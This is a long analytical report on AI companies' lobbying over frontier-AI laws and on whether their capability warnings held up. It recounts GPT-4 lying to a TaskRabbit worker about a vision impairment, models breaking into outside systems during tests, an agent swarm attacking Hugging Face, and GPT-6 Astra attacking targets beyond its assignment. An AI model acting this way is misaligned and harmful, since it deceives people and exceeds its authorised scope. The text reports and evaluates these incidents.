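Companies could also gain influence by supplying so much technical material that officials come to depend on them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal notices about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. The comments alone therefore gave little support to the idea that companies control regulators through information. But companies that can meet officials privately have less need to put their evidence in public comments.

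### SB 1047 and the turn against prior approval

In 2024 California's legislators passed SB 1047, a bill about the catastrophes the companies had described. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 calculations. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The bill didn't require a licence or ban open weights, and the shutdown duty didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded and controlled.

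OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, saying that Congress should make such rules and that a California law might drive engineers and companies out of the state. Meta argued that the legal risk would discourage developers from releasing models openly. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also campaigned against it. Elon Musk supported it, although it would probably have covered his own company, xAI.

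Anthropic took a middle position. In July it asked for changes that would weaken the bill, above all by stopping the state from penalising a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain.

SB 1047 would have been little use to a company trying to burden its smaller competitors, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and few of those competitors could spend that much. Newsom gave the bill's focus on expensive models as a reason for his veto, saying that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. OpenAI's opposition does not fit easily with its warnings. The year before, it had asked for federal licences, a stricter measure than SB 1047, which did not require developers to get permission.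 OpenAI's preference for a national law was reasonable, but Congress was not close to passing one.

In May 2025 Altman went further, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Two months earlier, in a submission to the White House, OpenAI had asked for a federal framework that would override state laws. By then, its main argument to Washington was that China might overtake the United States. This reversal is strong evidence that OpenAI had no lasting plan to keep competitors out through licences. It gives some support to the charge that the company wants control of frontier AI for itself, since it no longer wanted an agency that could stop it.

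### What the state laws require

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments.

The law applies to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Those with revenue above $500 million a year, counting affiliated companies, must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow it. The smaller ones have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The law's fines, which can reach $1 million per violation, apply only to the large developers. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a group to plan a public computing centre, which could help researchers and start-ups that can't afford their own.

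New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. It has the same $500 million revenue threshold and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support but still asked for a federal law. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses a systemic risk and gives its developer extra duties. It exempts less powerful open models from some paperwork.

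None of these laws gives existing companies an exclusive right to build frontier models or bans the release of open weights. They only weakly support the competitor charge, because the two state laws put their heaviest duties on the companies accused of wanting them.

The charge about control is stronger, because under SB 53 a developer writes the safety plan it has to follow. Officials can punish a company for breaking its plan but can't require a better one, so a company can comply by promising little and keeping its word. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, accuses Anthropic of something similar. In a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its voluntary safety policy. He adds that the framework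 contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company.

### Clark, Sacks and Amodei

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared people to a child who is afraid of the shapes in his dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. But people who look at today's AI, Clark wrote, find real and mysterious creatures. He was optimistic about how fast the technology would improve, and afraid partly because AI was beginning to help design its successors.

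Clark also told readers to force the companies to share economic data if they were anxious about jobs, and to publish what they knew if readers were worried about badly behaved models. The essay was a fear appeal, but he asked the public to press Anthropic for information and never proposed leaving the decisions to the company.

David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. He had been making a similar case since May, when he said on the All-In podcast that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries but that the company was exaggerating them to serve some agenda. Sacks was disputing how severe and how close the dangers were, but he did not deny that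 they existed. The partisan Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes these remarks approvingly.

Albergotti (2025), who covered the quarrel for Semafor in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed about the motive. He judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also called Sacks's charge convenient for people in the White House and at other companies who wanted AI to advance faster. His view of Clark and Amodei is an impression, and their sincerity would not settle the matter. He quotes the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried but thought the company encouraged others to build AI by making the problem look manageable.

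Amodei responded in a public statement on 21 October. He listed policies on which Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration and said that the company preferred a single federal standard but could not wait for Congress. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers, and that SB 53 exempted every company with revenue below $500 million.

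That was slightly wrong, since some of the law's lighter duties apply below the threshold, but his main point was sound. Hardly any start-up trains a model on that scale, and those that build products on Anthropic's models have no duties under the law. Sacks would have had a better case if he had complained about the cost of following different rules in fifty states, which can burden a company of any size. He could also have argued that Anthropic gained from a law that required what it already did. He could have made either argument without claiming that anyone was inventing dangers.

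### Pre-emption and campaign money

Sacks wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws by passing a federal law that would override them. The House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Amodei had argued against the ban in the New York Times, calling it too blunt while no federal standard existed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then looked for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft led to a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

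The companies and their investors also funded political campaigns. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund that announced more than $100 million in August 2025. It opposes candidates who want strict state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI says he did so in a personal capacity. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own similar funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

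| Company | Argument | Main request | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Future AI could do great harm | Federal licences above a capability threshold | Companies able to get a licence, and the public if the agency worked well |
| OpenAI, 2025 | China could overtake the US | No prior approval, and a federal framework that overrides the states | OpenAI and all its American competitors |
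| Anthropic, 2025 | AI could help terrorists or escape control | Published safety plans from the largest developers, and limits on chip sales to China | The public, Anthropic (which already had such a plan) and other American developers |
| Meta, 2024–25 | Strict rules would end open release | Defeat of SB 1047 and few state rules | Meta, and people who build on its free models |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024–25 | Rules for developers would crush start-ups | Laws against harmful uses, with little regulation of development | The start-ups it invests in, and large developers |
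| Nvidia, 2025 | Export limits would help Chinese chipmakers | Permission to sell more chips to China | Nvidia |

Critics accuse AI companies of seeking rules that would hold back their competitors. Only OpenAI's 2023 request resembles such a rule, and OpenAI abandoned it. The chip controls Anthropic has asked for do raise competitors' costs, but those competitors are in China. Most of the political spending supported companies that argued against regulation, mostly by warning about China, red tape or the fate of start-ups.

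### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's requests grew during 2026. In an essay that June, Amodei wrote that the company's earlier proposals were "not enough" but had felt like all that was possible. He argued that Claude Mythos Preview had since proved that AI models were tools of global and national strategic importance.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He proposed three steps:

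1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law might forbid it.
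3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models. He also wrote that the most effective method would be to regulate every American frontier company, including those unwilling to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes that passage to attack him.

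Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026), a Hungarian account of the essay, reports that Anthropic could not edit the evaluators' published findings but could remove material that was sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. It also reports Amodei's view that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

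Measures against distillation could also affect competition in the United States. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that in July Sacks objected to calling Chinese open-weight models tainted by theft. He said that American start-ups such as Cursor had built products on one of these models, and that the label would put "a dagger through the heart" of open-source development in America. Anthropic has a legitimate complaint if others copy its work against its terms. But if a government punished the copying by restricting the resulting models, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors, so the charge that it wants to limit competition has some force here.

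Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Hassabis also endorsed a version of the proposal. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the whole plan. Musk had not committed to anything specific.

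Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times made an accusation much like Sacks's, describing the plan as an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies".

### A cartel and its inspectors

Sacks replied the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to slow down, saying their companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He wrote that they should stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, or that they needed an approval process that replaced product liability. He also thought caution was good business, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous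 claims and because customers wanted predictable models.

He was right that either company could slow down alone, but it might then lose customers to the other. Each would find it easier to slow down if it knew the other would too. However, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a promise between competitors to develop models more slowly as an agreement to restrict output, which the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, may prohibit. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

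Without those laws, two leading companies could agree to improve their products more slowly and spend less on research, while customers had nowhere better to go. The companies could gain from this even if their fears were genuine. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, legislators, regulators and smaller companies worried that the narrow exemption Amodei wanted could strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Amodei had said he preferred a law that limited every frontier developer, which would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Sacks opposed such a law as well as the exemption.

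In August, Sacks had attacked a proposal for an industry regulator that he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. Its supporters compared it to FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. Sacks called the self-regulation a "fig leaf" for a new agency that would test and approve models before release, with companies queuing as drivers do for a licence. If he was right, the plan would have taken a good deal of control away from the companies, which counts against the charge that they were seeking control of frontier AI.

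His post in September also questioned whether METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative sets out the argument, claiming that some of METR's money came from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It acknowledges that METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article shows personal connections but cites no case of METR altering a finding to help Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes much further and claims that government regulation would put Amodei's associates in charge of all American AI. For that to happen, the government would have to choose those associates and nobody else. A rule requiring the regulator to pick evaluators with no financial or family ties to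 the companies they inspect would meet most of the objection.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who often writes about technology executives' manifestos, was willing to take Amodei's worry as genuine and agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares. The leading company gains the most from an arrangement that keeps everyone in roughly the same place, and it can find that arrangement sensible without any dishonest motive.

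### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord leaves each company largely responsible for supervising itself, as the control charge predicts. But Trump had ruled out a compulsory slowdown, so if a company had publicly asked for one, its signature is weak evidence of its preferences. Nvidia and Meta also signed, although they had long argued that other companies exaggerated the dangers. Calvin's list gives Anthropic's comment on the accord as "you can't do safety from second place". This repeats the careful-developer argument, but about an agreement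 that didn't require anyone to slow down.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Two weeks later, on 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to legislators. The draft would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each company regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

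The draft drew on a framework that Anthropic had published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would apply to a company only if it trains very large models and its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The spending test means that a well-funded laboratory with no sales could still be covered. Start-ups would be exempt, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for such an exemption.

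The draft was much less demanding about stopping a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could act on its own. California's SB 53 uses similar numbers to define the risks a developer has to plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could intervene.

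The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could reply that its bill was that strong federal law, but many of its usual allies disagreed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

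Mowshowitz also quotes a partial defence by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI. Bullock thought the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, and noted that it gave auditors better access to information than the FRONTIER Act did. He agreed that it was weaker on emergency shutdowns, but said that someone who cared about safety might still limit those powers if they expected a president to abuse them against a company the president disliked. Anthropic had reason to expect this because the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

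The draft is nevertheless some of the best evidence for the control charge. Anthropic was telling the public that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet, while asking Congress to make the government prove that a catastrophe was imminent before stopping a model. In 2024, when Trump was not in office, it had also asked that California not be allowed to act before harm occurred, so fear of his administration can't be the whole explanation. A company that knows its products well may honestly believe that officials would make bad decisions about them, but acting on that belief leaves the company in charge.

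Calvin's list includes a letter to Congress in which Anthropic played down a danger from its own models. The models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later abandoned that position. A company that wanted to frighten legislators at every opportunity would have described the incidents differently. Amodei answered Calvin by listing positions that had harmed Anthropic's interests, including its support for SB 53 and for export controls. Mowshowitz accepts that those two did significant harm.

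### The five principles of November

Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described a company long seen as the safety-minded one that now found itself on the defensive. It promised to revise the bill, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, and set out principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, lists five, for companies at or near the frontier:

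- They would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
- The government, or testers it had approved, would test and audit models. Officials could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait.
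- Models would have to meet safety and security standards that rise with their abilities, and officials could stop those that did not.

Amodei also wanted federal law to be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in many areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules. This was a large change from the October draft, which would have overridden important state laws and let officials halt a model only through a judge. Keeping companies liable also answered Sacks's complaint that they wanted regulation in place of liability.

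Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also argued that companies with armies of lawyers would write the rules and shut out everyone else. He added that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the regulator. The concern about the regulator is serious, since an official who can stop any model has a great deal of power. The concern about competitors applies poorly to the waiting period. The wait would apply only after a large increase in capability, so it would fall hardest on whichever company was improving fastest, and that company's competitors could use the time to catch up. It would protect Anthropic only if legislators made everyone near the frontier wait equally, or if Anthropic expected to fall behind.

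The change may also have had political causes. Democrats had largely resisted overriding state laws, and after the November elections they were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Mowshowitz had accused Anthropic of trying to get pre-emption through while Republicans still held Congress. By the end of November, passing it would have been much harder. Anthropic also needed the good opinion of some of the critics.

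If Congress turned the principles into law, Anthropic would be accepting an outside body with the power to block its models. Under the control charge, such a company would be expected to resist that. But principles are easier to support than the text of a statute. The October draft set thresholds for government action in dollars and deaths, whereas "unacceptable risk" can mean almost anything until it is defined. The amendments Anthropic proposes to that definition will be better evidence of what it wants than either essay.

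## Whether the reported dangers held up

A rule that lets officials stop an unacceptably dangerous model works only if someone can establish how dangerous the model is. The developer usually knows the most about this but has a stake in the answer. Since 2019, frontier developers have made several specific claims about what their models could do, and outsiders have checked some of them.

### GPT-2

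On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use such systems to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and published a version less than a tenth of the size. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later of Anthropic, were among the authors.

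The announcement was fairly restrained. OpenAI reported that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects, and that it sometimes described fires burning under water. The company called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. But it had let a few journalists use the full model in advance. EFF, an American digital-rights group, complained that this led to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers could not study the model. OpenAI had given them a bullet-point list of risks without a rigorous assessment to support it. Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted by The Next Web, thought the company had deliberately exaggerated the story.

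According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the partial release a fear-mongering publicity stunt. Altman would later make the same charge against Anthropic. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, thought withholding the full model would hurt academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from building their own copy. Two OpenAI researchers replied that they had not been confident good uses would outnumber bad ones. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

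OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described monitoring online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. They found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but nobody with the skill or a plan to do much, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They attributed the talk to the media attention that followed the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have given a few would-be abusers the idea.

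When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it could not see every threat. Governments and sophisticated criminals are the hardest to observe. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, so this misuse was possible even if nobody had been caught attempting it.

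The absence of misuse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of those nine months the public had only the smaller models. But the August model was almost as convincing as the full one. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people gave its output a credibility score of 6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model. *How to Share Dangerous AI* adds that by then OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete GPT-2. Withholding it can't have protected the public much after that. OpenAI was wrong, or at least several years early, to expect serious trouble from GPT-2, but it was right that people would use language models for disinformation. Since 2024 it has published reports on influence campaigns that used ChatGPT.

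### GPT-4 and the hired worker

*GPT-4 Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in March 2023, describes a test that has frightened audiences ever since. OpenAI had given an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), early access to GPT-4 to find out whether the model could copy itself and acquire money and computing power without human help. In one of ARC's tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether he was talking to a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and told him it had a vision impairment. The worker then gave it the solution.

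The Alignment Research Center later published the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much of the work people did. The researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name ("Mary Brown") and a debit card with $250. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen. When the model got stuck and planned to pass the puzzle to another copy of itself, the researcher deleted that plan and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

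OpenAI mentioned none of this in its summary, and it didn't mention that the attempt failed. The puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's answer, and the researcher ended the test.

However, nobody told GPT-4 to claim a disability, although giving it a woman's name invited it to pose as a person. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* plays this down by arguing that a chatbot produces statistically likely text and that poor eyesight is a likely excuse. That may explain how GPT-4 came up with the lie, but the worker was still deceived, and a fraudster could use such a tool to deceive people regardless of how it worked.

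Quanta suggests that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". But OpenAI weakened any advertising effect in the same section of its report, where it said that ARC had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself and gathering resources. It also cautioned that ARC had tested earlier versions of the model, not the final one. Much of the exaggeration came from people who retold the anecdote without the "ineffective" finding. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who does not sell AI models, told it on two television programmes and in the New York Times as proof that AI can manipulate people.

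The details are easy to get wrong in either direction. Quanta corrected its article in April 2026 because it had misdescribed how the humans intervened. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) acknowledges the "heavy human scaffolding" but still concludes that the episode proved GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation. One conversation with a worker who had already agreed to do the job can't prove such competence.

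### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's claims of 7 April 2026 were much more specific. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic was withholding the model from general release but eventually wanted to offer equally capable ones.

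Project Glasswing let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software. HotNews.ro counted 11 organisations, but these were only the named partners, which also included Apple, Cisco, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic set the price they would pay after the free preview.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical details on Anthropic's behalf in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Their most striking comparison tested whether models could turn already repaired flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The attacks targeted only that component, not the whole browser, but so large an increase is unlikely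 to be due to chance.

Carlini and colleagues also made more modest claims in places than the announcement did. Anthropic had publicised a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, as one of three examples of what the model could find. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their technical account that the flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit. In another case, Mythos Preview found a weakness in software that keeps customers of the same cloud service apart, but could not produce a working attack.

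Most of the claims were impossible to check in April, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They published hashes as a partial remedy. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a document, and changing a single letter of the document changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes a report on a flaw, readers can use the hash to confirm that it had already written that report in April. They can't tell from a hash whether the flaw is serious, or how many other reports turned out to be wrong.

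The security industry already had good reason to want the false-alarm rate, because a tool that reports a thousand flaws, of which ten are real, mostly wastes the time of the people who check them. Anthropic said in April that outside contractors had examined 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of cases. But Anthropic had filtered the findings and sent the contractors the most serious-looking ones, so the figure doesn't show how often the model raised a false alarm before filtering. Software can automatically confirm most findings of flaws that make a program mishandle its memory, but other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm.

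### What outsiders found

Better evidence came in May. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six independent security firms had assessed 1,752 of these and found that more than 90 per cent were real. That is a low rate of false alarms, but Anthropic took part in the assessment, and nobody had yet assessed most of the serious findings or reported on the 16,817 lesser ones.

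Glasswing's partners had meanwhile found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic. Techzine reports that one partner, the internet company Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds, and that its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. The partners may be biased, since they had free access to the model and some sell security products, but they had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own systems.

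A maintainer's decision to repair a flaw is stronger confirmation that it matters. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers by 22 May, and the maintainers had confirmed repairs to 97. The number is probably low because few people are available to do the work, but most of the flaws in Anthropic's total still lack that confirmation.

Some critics accepted that the flaws were real but doubted that it took a special model to find them. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, took the code surrounding several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised and gave it to small public models, which recognised much of what was wrong. But AISLE had already picked out the code that contained a flaw, so its test doesn't show that these models could have found the flaws in whole programs, as Mythos Preview had to. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview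 about a thousand times on one operating system, for just under $20,000, and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others.

The gap between the two may be smaller than Anthropic implied, because Anthropic's own procedure also narrowed the search. Anthropic had the model rank files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then pointed each run at a different file. Anyone could build similar software around a cheaper model. But AISLE didn't show cheap models turning flaws into complete attacks. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say this ability concerned Anthropic most and was one of its main reasons for restricting the model.

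The best independent evidence on attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025. The other simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, averaged 16.

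These results confirm that the model could attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. The institute said it could not be sure the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulated ones had no staff defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview also failed a simulation involving industrial equipment, though according to Techzine it later completed both simulations.

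When the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later that spring, it found similar cyber skills. This supports Anthropic's warning that such abilities would soon spread. It also makes withholding Mythos Preview look less like the only responsible option, since OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. Either one company had misjudged the risk or the safeguards made the difference, and tests of raw ability can't show which.

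### From fifty organisations to three tiers

Anthropic widened access in steps. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people, but did not explain how it calculated this. It also said that general release would need safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

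A week later Anthropic published a system card, its report on a model's abilities and risks, for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government order suspended both later in June, interrupting their release. By September Anthropic was offering an updated Fable to Claude's users. On 6 October it opened a larger programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. All three include Mythos 5.1, with fewer cyber requests blocked than for other customers.

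Within six months, Anthropic had gone from giving access to around 50 chosen organisations to letting a whole profession apply. This fits an effort to buy time for repairs better than an attempt to keep the technology to itself, but it also fits a plan to turn a scarce product into a widely sold one. In June Anthropic said it had recently released Claude Security, which uses its public models to scan customers' code. It was therefore selling a remedy for the danger it had publicised, though the flaws needed repairing whether or not it profited.

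There is no good way to tell whether the restriction prevented any attacks. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, criminals might have used it at once, or customers might have repaired their software faster. In 2019, EFF objected that OpenAI was misusing the language of computer security. Security researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer repairs it, but EFF argued that no manufacturer could repair the public's vulnerability to fake news. The comparison works much better for Mythos Preview, because its partners could repair their own programs. But only 97 repairs to open-source software had been confirmed by late May, so getting through the list of flaws would have required a long delay.

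### OpenAI restricts Astra

On 1 September 2026, five months after Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in its safety framework. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, OpenAI started releasing Astra to selected organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to give more defenders a less restricted version.

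Independent testing supports OpenAI's claim that Astra is dangerous without its safeguards. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of the model with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported on 28 September that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 per cent. All the attacks took place in a simulation.

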